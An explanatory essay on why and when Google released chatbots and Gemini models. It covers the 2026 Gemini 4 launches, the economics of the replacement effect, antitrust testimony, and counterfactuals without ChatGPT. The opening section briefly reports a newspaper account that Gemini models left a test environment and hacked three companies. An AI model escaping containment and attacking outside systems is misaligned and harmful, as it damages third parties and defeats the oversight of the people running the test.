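Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 but at first gave it only to selected cybersecurity partners, with no date for a public launch. It was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access to models before release. Two weeks later it opened Argon to developers, businesses and paying subscribers around the world.

The worry was that a model good at finding security flaws could help attackers as well as defenders. In July, Google had already restricted a smaller model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, to governments and a limited group of partners because criminals could misuse it, according to InternetUA's *Google знову відклала Gemini 3.5 Pro* (2026). Google may also have had another reason to be careful. *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* (Moon, 2026) describes a *Wall Street Journal* report that Gemini models had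 left a test environment and hacked three companies.

With the general release, Google opened its Fairwind Program to hundreds more partners. The program gives vetted defenders a version of Argon without its usual limits on cybersecurity work, according to CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses*. Google also said it had evaluated Argon under its Frontier Safety Framework for risks including malicious use and misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what its developers or users intend (Financial Express' *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026).

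On 28 October Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon in the same way, giving some trusted defenders access first. Pichai wrote in his launch post that Carbon, coming two weeks after Argon's release, "shows the pace at which we're pushing the frontier", but he also promised to roll it out "gradually + responsibly". The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Carbon* reproduces the post.

Google opened Carbon to consumers 13 days after announcing it, the same delay as for Argon, whereas Gemini 3 went into search on its first day. The delay gave defenders a little time to fix flaws, but it was far shorter than the 22 months that LaMDA waited. It was also too short for outsiders to study a model in depth, unless Google gave them access before the announcement. Google was also trying hard to win customers, and it sold Argon to developers at half the normal price until the end of November.

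### Is Google still reacting?

Google returned to the top of the Artificial Analysis index with Carbon, at least by Pichai's account in October. It went from winner in late 2025 to laggard in mid-2026 and back within a year, so whether it is "reacting" depends heavily on which month you look at.

Kavukcuoglu told the *Financial Times* on 30 November 2026, exactly four years after ChatGPT's release, that the company had always focused on the frontier, meaning the most capable models anyone has built. He credited the faster pace to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). If he is right, Google would have sped up in 2026 whatever OpenAI did. Google offers some support for this, saying that teams using Argon in its coding tool submitted over 35% more code written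 by AI agents and undid nearly a third fewer changes.

This may not be the whole explanation. The figures are Google's own, they cover ordinary software work more than AI research, and the head of a laboratory would rather credit its technology than its rivals. 凤凰网's *谷歌连发“王炸”模型，逆袭背后秘诀何在？* (2026) reported that Google released its four Gemini 4 models in about 50 days. That burst followed seven months without a new leading model, so some of it was probably work that had piled up.

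ChatGPT is no longer the obvious cause of Google's releases. Reuters described Gemini 4 as an attempt to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI, and named Anthropic first. In 2022 Google was reacting to one product, as a memo to its engineers stated. In 2026 it faced several strong competitors, and would have been under pressure even without OpenAI. No similar document has come out that ties a Google launch to any one competitor.

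Hassabis said in September 2026 that he supported a slower pace of AI development. By then he no longer ran Google DeepMind, and Pichai had told staff that Hassabis was spending much of his time "engaging externally". Later that month Google announced Argon. Hassabis's successor, Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that "being at the frontier is priority zero" (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). Kavukcuoglu decides what to release, so his statement is the better guide to Google's plans.

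## Why did ChatGPT move Google when its own research had not?

Google learned little about the technology from ChatGPT. Its researchers already knew that a better next-word predictor made a better chatbot, and LaMDA had been holding conversations inside the company since 2021. But ChatGPT gave Google more to lose by waiting. While nobody else had a popular chatbot, Google lost almost nothing by holding its own back, and releasing it risked public errors and fewer searches. After November 2022, people who wanted a chatbot could get one whether or not Google released its own.

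This explanation fits the order of events well, but it doesn't fit everything Google did, and the company faced other pressures that winter.

### Why a company may hold back a good product

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a monopolist gains less from a new product than a newcomer would, because part of what it earns from the new product replaces money it was already earning from the old one. Economists call this the replacement effect.

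Suppose a company earns $100 million a year from a search engine. A chatbot would bring in $60 million a year and cost $20 million to run, but people who used it would search less, and the search engine's earnings would fall by $50 million a year. The table shows what each company gains by launching the chatbot, in millions of dollars a year.

| Who launches | Chatbot revenue | Running cost | Search revenue the launch costs the company | Gain from launching |
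| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The search company, with no rival | 60 | 20 | 50 | −10 |
| A newcomer | 60 | 20 | 0 | +40 |
| The search company, after the newcomer | 30 | 20 | 0 | +10 |

In the last row, the two companies share the chatbot revenue equally. The newcomer's chatbot has already taken the $50 million from the search engine, so the search company loses nothing more by launching its own. It would now hurry to launch a chatbot that it would have refused to launch a year earlier with the same technology.

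The economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery objected in 1982 that a monopolist that expects a newcomer may have more reason to move first, because it has more to lose. If the search company in the example could keep the newcomer out by launching early, it would lose $10 million a year. If it waited, it would lose $50 million of search revenue and get back only $10 million from its late chatbot, a net loss of $40 million. The replacement effect therefore keeps a company waiting only as long as it doesn't expect anyone else to launch soon.

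### Did Google expect a challenger?

The best evidence on this comes from the antitrust case that the US Justice Department and 11 states brought over Google's search business in October 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly by paying phone makers, wireless carriers and browser developers to make Google their default search engine. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) sets out his remedies and updates his findings to account for generative AI (systems such as chatbots that produce new text or images).

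Mehta identified "freedom from threats" as one of the benefits Google got from the contracts. The contracts covered the places where people enter roughly half of all US search queries, and he found that competitors had largely stopped investing in search as a result. Satya Nadella of Microsoft testified that investors regarded search as Silicon Valley's "biggest no fly zone". Google therefore had good reason to think it was in the top row of the example's table.

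ChatGPT got around the contracts because it was not a search engine. OpenAI did not have to persuade Apple or Samsung to install it, since people could visit a website. MLex quotes an internal Google document from the 2025 hearings on remedies, which warned that AI allowed other companies "to reach users rapidly" and that Google risked "ceding a new ecosystem". Google had protected itself well against rival search engines like Bing, but much less well against a different kind of product that answered some of the same questions.

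The government's lawyers also argued that Google invested less when it felt safe. HackerNoon's *Google’s Contracts Reduce Investment And Innovation Among Market Participants* reproduces this part of their filing. Their economist, Michael Whinston, testified that "Google is going to run faster if it has more competition." The lawyers gave the example of a 2018 proposal to make it easier for someone typing "Facebook" to go straight to the site, skipping the search results page. A Google manager blocked it, worried about losing people who would have used other things on that page. The lawyers added that Google would have shown fewer ads under the proposal.

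That is a small example of the replacement effect, but it is one feature out of thousands, and Google's opponents chose it. A better test came in Europe, where a 2018 ruling by the European Commission meant Google had to let people setting up Android phones choose their search app. Google expected to lose revenue. According to the filing, it then spent millions of dollars and assigned extra engineers to a programme called "Go Big in Europe", which added features such as better sports highlights and more local content. The company and its research were the same, and it improved its product where it expected to lose users.

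### Did Google hold its chatbot back to protect search?

The Justice Department argued at trial that Google was far ahead in generative AI but kept the technology back for fear of losing its search monopoly (Alba and Nylen, 2023, *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance*). Its lawyers cited the speed of Google's response to Microsoft as proof. Similar claims about delayed technology had helped the government break up AT&T in the 1980s.

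The speed of Google's response is weaker evidence than it seems about why it had waited. Google could launch Bard within months because it already had LaMDA, and it would have had LaMDA whatever its reason for waiting. Bard's errors also fit Google's claim that the technology wasn't ready. The lawyers showed that Google had the staff and the models to move sooner, but not why it chose to wait.

Google's treatment of its other AI products counts against the Justice Department's theory. If Google had been protecting its search advertising, it should have been willing to release products that didn't compete with search. But it did not release Imagen, its image generator, or use LaMDA for the video game characters and phone calls that the product team had suggested. A general fear of embarrassment explains all of these decisions, while the replacement effect explains only why Google held back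 the general chatbot.

Google was also cautious about search before chatbots. Pandu Nayak, a senior search executive called as a witness by Google's lawyers, testified that for years Google had kept machine learning out of its search rankings because it wanted people to be able to understand them. Google began using it in 2015, but he said the company still did not let large models do all of the ranking because that would be risky.

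In his remedies opinion, Mehta named three benefits that Google had gained illegally: freedom from threats, data from users, and revenue. He did not list a delayed chatbot. So the replacement effect was probably one reason for Google's caution before ChatGPT, but the evidence is circumstantial. The effect explains more convincingly why waiting stopped making sense after ChatGPT launched.

### The threat to search revenue

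Google had a lot to lose. Its search advertising revenue had passed $146 billion by 2021, according to figures in the opinion, so losing even 1% of that would have cost it about $1.5 billion a year.

The threat took longer to arrive than many people expected that winter. Mehta noted that no witness at the first trial, in autumn 2023, had called generative AI a near-term threat to search engines. The first witness at the remedies hearing, in spring 2025, did. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, probably because people were using chatbots.

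Witnesses had reasons to exaggerate or understate the importance of chatbots. In 2023 Google's executives played them down, when evidence that the company had withheld something revolutionary would have strengthened the case against it. By 2025 Google benefited from describing fierce competition, because this made harsh remedies look less necessary. Apple also had an interest, since Google had paid it an estimated $20 billion in 2022 and the government was asking the judge to ban such payments. He refused, mainly because a ban could hurt phone makers, browser developers and consumers, but he also wrote that heavy investment in AI companies made it easier to let Google keep paying.

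Google's own measurements are more useful than the testimony about the future. Sissie Hsiao, who had led work on the Gemini app, told the court that Google tracks "cannibalization", its term for searches that people make in a chatbot instead of on Google. She said Gemini was replacing few Google searches. Chatbots had hardly reduced searches by people who want to buy something, which are the ones advertisers pay for. Google's US search queries had risen by 1.5 to 2% since it introduced AI Overviews, which seem to have helped.

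Google was therefore reacting to a possible loss, and its later revenue can't show whether it was afraid in December 2022. Hsiao also said that Google wanted Gemini to send shopping questions to its search engine, where it could show ads. Gemini had no ads at the time. Google's search business was still shaping Gemini more than two years after ChatGPT's release, as the replacement effect would predict.

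Any company's chatbot could have created this fear, but only if it became popular enough. Meta opened BlenderBot 3, a much less popular chatbot, to Americans in August 2022, and Google did not visibly respond. Having a rich backer still helped OpenAI, because OpenAI offered ChatGPT free to millions of people and every answer costs money to produce. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI by the time of the first trial.

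### Proof that people would put up with mistakes

Before ChatGPT, Google knew from its raters how often its chatbot was wrong, but laboratory tests could not show whether millions of people would keep using a program that sometimes made things up.

The public response to ChatGPT settled that question in a few weeks. Pichai later said the response surprised him. This is believable, because he could not have predicted it from the AI Test Kitchen's narrow demos. The response would also explain why Google's leaders expected the public to forgive Bard's faults as long as Google called it an experiment.

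Google only partly changed its mind. In October 2023 its search chief, Prabhakar Raghavan, told the court that people had come to expect "magic" from language models and that "the magic isn't quite there yet". Alba and Nylen report that Google's AI search answers were then available in only three countries, to people who had opted in, and carried a warning about their limitations. Several million Americans had tried them.

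Google seems to have concluded that users would accept mistakes from a product they had chosen to try and knew was unfinished. It does not seem to have decided that mistakes no longer mattered, and it did not show generated answers to everyone in the United States until May 2024.

The information would have been just as useful if it had come from any other company with a popular chatbot. Microsoft's money did not directly affect it. OpenAI's small reputation may even have made its experiment easier to run, since few people outside the industry expected much of the company.

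### Did someone else going first make errors cheaper?

A company that releases a chatbot second can point to the first company when something goes wrong. It also looks less reckless, because the public has already seen what chatbots do. On this view, OpenAI took the blame for introducing an unreliable technology, so Google could follow with less risk to its reputation.

There is some support for this. In court, Elizabeth Reid defended Bard's wrong answer partly by saying that Microsoft's announcement had contained errors too. She could not have used that defence if Google had gone first.

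But investors and journalists judged Google harshly. Alphabet's share price fell sharply after Bard gave one wrong answer in an advertisement, even though ChatGPT had been making things up in public for more than two months. Jeff Dean had told staff that wrong answers were a bigger risk for Google than for a start-up, and the reaction to Bard suggests he was right. ChatGPT probably increased the risk of having no chatbot more than it reduced the risk of having a bad one.

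A first mover also has to be well received to make it easier for others to follow. Microsoft's chatbot Tay had made Google more careful, according to LaMDA's first product manager. In November 2022, Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model for scientific writing, within three days of its release because critics showed it producing convincing nonsense. ChatGPT came out two weeks later. If it had been received the same way, Google's executives might have felt they were right to wait.

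A popular chatbot from any company could have made errors more acceptable. Microsoft's involvement may have made the risk easier for Google to justify than a start-up's would have, since Microsoft also had a famous name to protect and decided to take the risk. Google had already begun work on its response before Microsoft made that decision, so Microsoft's example could only have affected how Google launched Bard, or how widely.

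### Microsoft and the wish to make Google dance

Bass (2023) reported that Microsoft hoped its new Bing, built on OpenAI's technology, would gain ground on Google by being the first to offer conversational answers in search. In an interview with The Verge, Nadella called Google the "800-pound gorilla" of search and said he hoped it would want to show it could dance. "And I want people to know that we made them dance," he added (Fortune, 2023).

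Google had already announced Bard when this remark was published. The remark is good evidence of what Microsoft wanted, but not of why Google acted. Google was already building Bard, though Microsoft's event probably determined which day Google announced it.

Microsoft made the threat to search more direct by connecting OpenAI's model to Bing, and the opinion helps to explain why. A language model answers from its training data, which does not cover later events, and retraining takes weeks or months. "Grounding" solves this by having the system look things up with a search engine before it answers, as LaMDA and Sparrow could. ChatGPT could not do this when it came out, so it was a poor replacement for Google when people wanted news or prices. Bing gave OpenAI's model an up-to-date index of the web.

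A chatbot that could search the web needed a good search engine, and very few companies had one. OpenAI later asked Google for access to its search results, and Google declined. Without Microsoft, OpenAI's chatbot would probably have taken longer to threaten ordinary searches.

Microsoft could also compete for Google's contracts. In April 2023 the *New York Times* reported that Samsung was considering replacing Google with Bing as the default search engine on its phones. *Google's search dominance made it complacent* (Meyer, 2023) put the contract's value to Google at about $3 billion a year. Google employees were surprised when the company asked them to help prepare a pitch to keep Samsung, and one wrote, "Wow, okay, that's wild." Google was meanwhile adding AI to its search engine under the name Project Magi, which became AI Overviews, and planning a new search engine.

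Samsung could not have replaced Google's search engine with ChatGPT, so this pressure depended on Microsoft. The news came out after Bard opened, so it is more relevant to the changes in search than to Google's chatbot. Samsung might also have been bargaining for better terms. It stayed with Google, and the two companies extended their contract in July 2024.

Losing a default position would have been costly even if people preferred Google, because some might have tried Bing and stayed with it. Mehta cited a study in which Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to switch from Google to Bing for two weeks. A third of those who accepted kept using Bing afterwards, and 64% of those who stayed said it was better than they had expected.

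Bing ended up taking very little of the search market from Google. The American Economic Liberties Project's *The Google Search Trial* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Bing's share of searches rose at first but soon returned to 3%, its level in January 2023. The group campaigns against monopolies and wanted to show that AI had not weakened Google's dominance, but the figure comes from the newspaper. Nadella later attributed his challenge to Google to "exuberance", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023). Google knew none of this in February 2023, when it had to decide how to respond.

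The threat to Google's default placement with Samsung depended more than any other pressure on which company moved first. A company without a search engine could have frightened Google with a popular chatbot, but it could not have bid to become Samsung's default search engine. Microsoft could in principle have made that bid without OpenAI, using another company's model or its own, if it had found one good enough.

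### Pressure from investors

Before ChatGPT came out, investors were pressing Alphabet to cut costs. In mid-November 2022 TCI, a hedge fund that owned about $6 billion of Alphabet's shares, publicly urged the company to employ fewer people and pay them less. Launching a chatbot that was expensive to run and earned nothing would have worked against that demand.

Google told staff to work on a response to ChatGPT well before investors began to sell its shares over AI. Alphabet's shares fell after the Bard announcement in February, and by more than 3% on the day of the report about Samsung, according to Meyer.

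Larry Page and Sergey Brin also hold just over half of Alphabet's votes, so other shareholders cannot force a decision on them. Shareholders can still put pressure on a chief executive, and falling share prices hurt employees who are paid partly in shares. Investors may have made it harder for Google to slow down again in 2023, but they probably weren't the reason it first sped up. Any successful competitor could have caused the same worry, although in both of these cases investors had Microsoft in mind.

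### Explanations that don't involve OpenAI

Advertising was already slowing before ChatGPT came out. YouTube's advertising revenue fell in the third quarter of 2022. In the fourth quarter, revenue in Alphabet's main search category was about 2% lower than a year before. ChatGPT was available for only one month of that quarter, so it cannot have caused much of the drop.

The slowdown is a poor explanation for Bard, which carried no advertising, cost money to run, and might have taken people away from the searches that paid for it. It could still have made Google's leaders more willing to take risks in general, since a company whose main business has stopped growing might look harder for something new.

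The 12,000 job cuts Google announced on 20 January 2023 would very likely have happened without ChatGPT. Pichai told staff that the company had hired for a different economy during two years of rapid growth, and Alphabet's workforce had grown by more than 30,000 in 2022 alone. Meta and Microsoft had also hired heavily during the pandemic. Meta announced 11,000 job cuts three weeks before ChatGPT's release, and Microsoft, which stood to gain from ChatGPT, announced 10,000 two days before Google did. Google's cuts may still have made it easier for its managers to move people to AI.

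The most serious alternative explanation is that the technology had become good enough to release. Raghavan told the court that Google had been "gradually developing" it out of public view, which implies that a release was coming. Microsoft's leaders had judged OpenAI's newest model ready in the summer of 2022, before they could see the public's response to ChatGPT, so Google's leaders might have reached the same conclusion about their own models within a year or so.

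Better technology does not explain Bard's launch well. Bard ran on a small version of LaMDA, so Google could have built it earlier, and employees were still finding serious errors in it. Better technology explains much more of what Google did afterwards. Google moved Bard to PaLM 2 in May 2023, and AI Overviews ran on a Gemini model that didn't exist when ChatGPT came out.

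## What would Google have done if ChatGPT had not appeared?

Google would probably have opened a general chatbot to the public anyway, some months later than it did. The evidence is what Google was planning before ChatGPT came out and what people who worked there have said since. Those people disagree widely. One thinks Google was about to release a chatbot in autumn 2022, and another thinks it would have kept the technology to itself until a competitor forced it to release a product. All of them assume that OpenAI still exists, and the question is much harder if it never did.

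### Was there a launch plan?

A Google plan to launch a general chatbot, dated before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, would settle much of the argument, but none has become public. Google had a good reason to disclose one at the 2023 antitrust trial, where the government accused it of holding back its chatbot to protect its search business. A launch date set before ChatGPT would have helped rebut that accusation. Google's lawyers may have had such a plan and not needed it, so the lack of one in public suggests, but does not prove, that none existed.

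The plans Google did announce were small. On 2 November 2022 it said it would add Imagen, its image generator, to the AI Test Kitchen app, where users would be able to design a city around a theme or dress up a cartoon monster, but not type any request they liked. Google had also invited authors to try Wordcraft, a writing assistant built on LaMDA. One of them, the novelist Robin Sloan, told O'Brien that it was of little use to him, though he believed Google was being "thoughtful and cautious". Google was letting in a few more people at a time, and at that pace a chatbot for everyone looked more than a few months away.

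Zoubin Ghahramani, the Google research vice president who said "not at this stage" that same month, added that he did not think it would be responsible for Google "to be the people driving that". This is a reason not to go first, but it leaves room for following another company. His comments are valuable evidence because he made them before anyone had a reason to explain away a missed chance. However, he worked in research, so he might not have known about every product plan.

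Only Blake Lemoine, the engineer who claimed that LaMDA was sentient, has described a Google plan older than ChatGPT. He told Futurism in spring 2023 that Google was already working on what became Bard in mid-2021, and that it was "on the verge of releasing something in the fall of 2022". He said Google then deleted it, partly because of safety concerns he had raised. He did not think OpenAI had changed Google's course.

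Lemoine had some inside knowledge, because he spent part of 2021 testing LaMDA for bias. But he was never on the team that built it, and Google suspended him in June 2022, so he was not there that autumn. His story also gives him an important part in what happened. On the other hand, he was defending Google against the charge that it had let OpenAI push it around, even though Google had fired him.

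Lemoine says Google dropped the plan, so even if he is right about it, his account does not show that Google was about to launch a chatbot when ChatGPT came out. His claim that OpenAI made no difference also conflicts with the memo that told LaMDA's team to prioritize a response "as a result of ChatGPT".

### Pichai's two guesses

Sundar Pichai was better placed than anyone to know what Google would have done without ChatGPT, because he could have approved or stopped a launch. He has twice guessed how much longer Google would have waited to launch a chatbot.

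The first time was in October 2025, at a conference run by the software company Salesforce. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, reminded Pichai that a little company in San Francisco had overtaken Google. Pichai gave OpenAI credit for going first and said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". He said the chatbot still had many problems and that people would not have accepted Google releasing it in that state, according to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*.

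City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round* quotes Pichai's sentence as beginning "We knew in a different world". He was more likely guessing, since he also said "probably" and "maybe", but if he meant "knew" literally, he was remembering a plan.

Pichai made the second guess in an interview on the podcast Cheeky Pint, which PPC Land dates to 7 April 2026. He said that LaMDA was in effect ChatGPT, and reminded the hosts of the engineer who had thought the model was sentient. He added that somewhere else in the multiverse, "Google probably shipped that nine months later or something like that", but did not specify the date from which he was counting.

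In the same interview, Pichai said that in 2022 Google did not have a complete version of LaMDA trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's replies, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the chatbot is trained to write replies that the second model scores highly. OpenAI used RLHF for ChatGPT, while Google had used people's ratings of LaMDA mainly to filter and rank its replies. Pichai said the version he saw was much more toxic and that Google couldn't possibly have released it then.

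Google was closer to having such a chatbot than this suggests. DeepMind had used RLHF to train Sparrow, the chatbot it described in September 2022, although people who tried to make Sparrow break its rules still succeeded 8% of the time. The difficulty was partly that Brain and DeepMind were separate, and without ChatGPT they would probably have stayed separate for longer.

Pichai also gave a reason to think Google would have been slow. He said OpenAI was lucky to see its models improve at coding through its work with GitHub, Microsoft's site for storing and sharing code. The improvements from one GPT model to the next may have been clearer in coding than in ordinary conversation, and Google may have missed that signal.

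Pichai has an interest in saying "a few months", because it implies that Google already had the product and was sensibly finishing it, which makes the company look neither complacent nor reckless. He also said this about three years after the events, and he has never given a date or cited a document.

### How much earlier did Bard come?

Bard opened on 21 March 2023, 111 days after ChatGPT. The table compares that date with the launch dates that different accounts imply.

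| Account | Google's launch without ChatGPT | How much earlier Bard really came |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lemoine: autumn 2022 | Before or around ChatGPT's release | Not earlier |
| Pichai: nine months after the LaMDA episode of June 2022 | March 2023 | Not earlier |
| Pichai: "a few months" after ChatGPT, taken as three | 28 February 2023 | Not earlier |
| The same, taken as six | 30 May 2023 | 70 days |
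| Pichai: nine months after ChatGPT | 30 August 2023 | 162 days, a little over five months |
| Nemade: not until a competitor forced it | No date | No limit |

The answer depends on when Pichai's nine months began. Prater (2022), in *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient*, reported on 12 June 2022 that Google had put Lemoine on leave the week before. If the nine months began then, they ended in early March 2023, about two weeks before Bard opened, and Google would have launched at almost the same time without ChatGPT.

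Pichai's words fit this reading quite well, since he had just been talking about Lemoine. This reading would also make his two guesses agree, because early March 2023 was about three months after ChatGPT's release. But if Google would have launched in March anyway, it is hard to see why it set a 100-day deadline, moved staff from other departments and weakened its own reviewers' objections. Pichai may have remembered that Google released a chatbot in March 2023 and used that date in his guess about what would have happened without ChatGPT.

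If the nine months run from ChatGPT, Google's reaction brought the launch forward by about five months. Nine months is a long time to call "a few", but the wording of the remarks is too loose to settle which reading is right. The longer delay is more believable because it fits Google's hurry that winter much better.

### Insiders who expected a longer wait

Gaurav Nemade, LaMDA's first product manager, told Kantrowitz he was convinced that Google would have held the technology back if OpenAI had not forced it to act. He had good reason to be pessimistic, because he had seen his own team's product ideas come to nothing. But he may not have noticed that the people refusing him were slowly changing their minds.

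Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, remembers the same frustration over LaMDA. "We were desperate to try and ship it. We couldn't ship it," he said on a podcast, according to ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’*. He thought about half of his colleagues were "brutal skeptics" who argued that LaMDA would never be safe, would always make things up, and would undermine Google's search business. The other half, he thought, saw it as the future of search.

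Google's public explanations had never mentioned a threat to its search business, so Suleyman's recollection is useful evidence that employees did worry about it. He doesn't say whether the executives who made the decision shared that worry.

ITPro presents Suleyman's remarks as a claim that Google nearly beat OpenAI, but in the quotes he describes a company that could not decide to launch. ITPro says he left to start Inflection AI several months before ChatGPT came out, although the same article also says he was still at Google at the time. So he probably can't say what Google was planning in late 2022. He now runs Microsoft's AI business and competes with Google, which gives him a reason to make Google sound timid.

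Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023. He told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that Google had chatbots for a long time and behaved "very responsibly" by not releasing them. "But you can only do that when you're the leader," he said. He added that Google had "no choice" once OpenAI gave ChatGPT to Microsoft.

Hinton was openly sympathetic to Google. He said one of his reasons for leaving was to be able to tell the public how responsible the company had been, because his praise would be more credible from outside. He was a researcher and did not make product decisions. *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) reports that he told the *New York Times* that Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology. Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google* gives a fuller version of the remark,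 in which this was true only until 2022, when competition from Microsoft threatened Google's main business.

His explanation is less flattering to Google than his praise. If Google could be careful only while it was ahead, its restraint would have lasted only until another company had a chatbot that people wanted, whether or not that company was OpenAI. He may be wrong about the exact trigger, since Google began work on its response before Microsoft showed its new Bing. But his general point still holds, and it implies that Google would not have delayed indefinitely, as Nemade suggests it would have.

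### What Hassabis wanted

Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind in 2022, told the *Guardian* in 2025 that if he'd had his way, he would have left AI in the lab for longer and done more things like DeepMind's AlphaFold. He expanded on the remark in 2026, when the interviewer Cleo Abram read it back to him on her programme *Huge Conversations*.

In his ideal world, he said, the best scientists would work together in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries share. They would understand each step towards AGI before taking the next, which might take "a decade or even two decades longer". Meanwhile, people would benefit from specialized systems that could help find new medicines or materials.

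Hassabis seems to have held a similar view before ChatGPT. In November 2022, a few weeks before its release, he told *Time* that he "would advocate not moving fast and breaking things" (Perrigo, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*). He compared some people in his field to experimenters who don't realize they are holding dangerous material.

But Hassabis was describing what he wanted, and did not claim that Google would have done it. The extra decade or two is also how long he would have taken to reach AGI, which doesn't show how long Google would have waited to release a chatbot. He did not control Google's AI work outside DeepMind in 2022, and Google had refused in 2021 to give DeepMind the independence he wanted. A shared scientific project would also have needed other companies and governments to join.

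He told Abram that people who build a chatbot, as Google's researchers had, are so aware of its flaws that they don't realize others will find it useful anyway. He had thought that language might need one to three more breakthroughs. So Google may have been waiting partly because it underestimated its chatbots, and a company can keep making that mistake until someone outside corrects it.

He wanted more time in the lab than any other executive did, but he also saw benefits in what happened. The public can now try AI that is perhaps three to six months behind what the laboratories have, and millions of users find faults that internal testing misses. Google would not have had that information if it had waited.

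### Who else might have gone first?

Suppose OpenAI had kept its models but had not released ChatGPT that November. Google would then have launched on whichever of two dates came first:

Google's launch = the earlier of (the date it would have chosen alone) and (the date of a rival's popular chatbot + Google's response time)

Google took 111 days to respond to ChatGPT with Bard. If it had instead been responding to a later chatbot from another company, and had taken as long, Bard would have come out 111 days after that chatbot.

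Microsoft and OpenAI were still the most likely to go first. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and Microsoft was already working on a chatbot for Bing, which it presented on 7 February 2023. If Google had responded to the new Bing in 111 days, as it did to ChatGPT, its chatbot would have launched on 29 May 2023, 69 days later than Bard. If it had instead responded to GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023, the same delay would put the launch on 3 July, 104 days later than Bard.

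These estimates could be wrong in either direction. ChatGPT's success probably made Microsoft and OpenAI hurry as well, so their launches might have come later without it. But a chatbot inside Bing threatened Google's search business directly, so Google might have responded in less than 111 days.

Anthropic had an unreleased version of Claude in 2022, so it could have released a chatbot first. It was unlikely to want to, because it was holding Claude back until public systems were nearly as good. Without ChatGPT those systems would have been weaker, and Anthropic would have had more reason to wait. But it was a young company that needed money to train expensive models, and it could not have kept doing only research for very long. It opened Claude to customers on 14 March 2023, the same day as GPT-4, but ChatGPT had already changed the situation.

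The former LaMDA researchers Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas opened their chatbot, Character.AI, to the public in September 2022, more than two months before ChatGPT. Google did not visibly react. Character.AI let people talk to imitations of celebrities and fictional characters, which was entertaining but didn't replace a search engine. It might have become a more serious threat, but only with a more general product or many more users.

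Meta was the most willing of the large companies to release unfinished chatbots, but neither BlenderBot 3 nor Galactica had caught on. In February 2023 Meta gave researchers access to LLaMA, a much better model, and other people soon built chatbots on it. LLaMA might have led to a popular chatbot by the middle of 2023, although Meta finished it after ChatGPT's release and may have been influenced by ChatGPT.

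Inflection came too late to be a strong candidate to take OpenAI's place. Suleyman said the company raised $1.5 billion and built a system with 22,000 specialized chips, but ITPro notes that it released its chatbot after OpenAI did, and by then, he said, "all bets were off".

Suleyman, Shazeer and De Freitas were all frustrated at Google and started companies that built chatbots. Google's caution therefore helped to create some of the competitors that would have ended that caution. The longer Google waited, the more of its staff would have had a reason to leave and do the same.

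Pichai expects surprises of this kind. On Cheeky Pint he said that in consumer internet businesses there will always be three people somewhere building prototypes, and he compared ChatGPT to YouTube, which appeared while Google was working on its own video search. If he is right, some small group would have found out that people like chatbots even if OpenAI had not. OpenAI was already selling access to its models, so the group would not have needed to train its own.

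Google would most likely have opened a general chatbot to the public between late May and the end of September 2023, two to six months later than it did. Pichai's nine months, counted from ChatGPT's release, end within that range. Google could have waited until 2024 only if Microsoft had also held back or nobody had managed to make a chatbot popular. Neither seems likely, because OpenAI had already trained its models and Microsoft was eager to use them.

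### If OpenAI had never existed

The 111 days, the nine months and the launches of Bing and GPT-4 don't help answer the second question, how Google would have behaved without OpenAI, because they all came after OpenAI had spent seven years building models.

It is also difficult to imagine a world without OpenAI that is otherwise the same, because Google was one of the reasons OpenAI existed. According to Fortune, Google's purchase of DeepMind inspired Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others to join forces. Altman's 2015 email to Musk clearly shows his fear of Google.

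Microsoft's investment came partly from the same fear. In June 2019 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed Satya Nadella and Bill Gates about OpenAI. The email became public in 2024 through the antitrust case over Google's search business. Scott wrote that the gap between Google and Microsoft in training models had made him "very, very worried". Microsoft had needed about six months to train its own copy of BERT, Google's language model, because its computer systems were inadequate. By then Google had had about a year to put BERT into its products and start on larger models. Scott was also impressed by how well Gmail could complete people's sentences.

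Nadella forwarded the email to his finance chief to explain why he wanted to make the deal. Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI the next month. These messages are strong evidence of motive because the executives were writing privately about a decision they were about to make.

Google's purchase of DeepMind helped prompt the founding of OpenAI, and Google's lead helped persuade Microsoft to fund it. ChatGPT then made Google hurry. Google's conduct in 2023 therefore does not by itself prove that OpenAI's founders were right to fear Google, because OpenAI helped cause that conduct.

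Without OpenAI, Microsoft would still have been worried about being behind Google and would still have had the money to act. It could have paid another group of scientists or relied on its own researchers, who in February 2020 published a language model with 17 billion parameters, the largest anyone had announced by then. It would probably have tried to catch up with Google, but it is impossible to know whether it would have succeeded by 2022, or whether it would have thought of using a free chatbot to do so.

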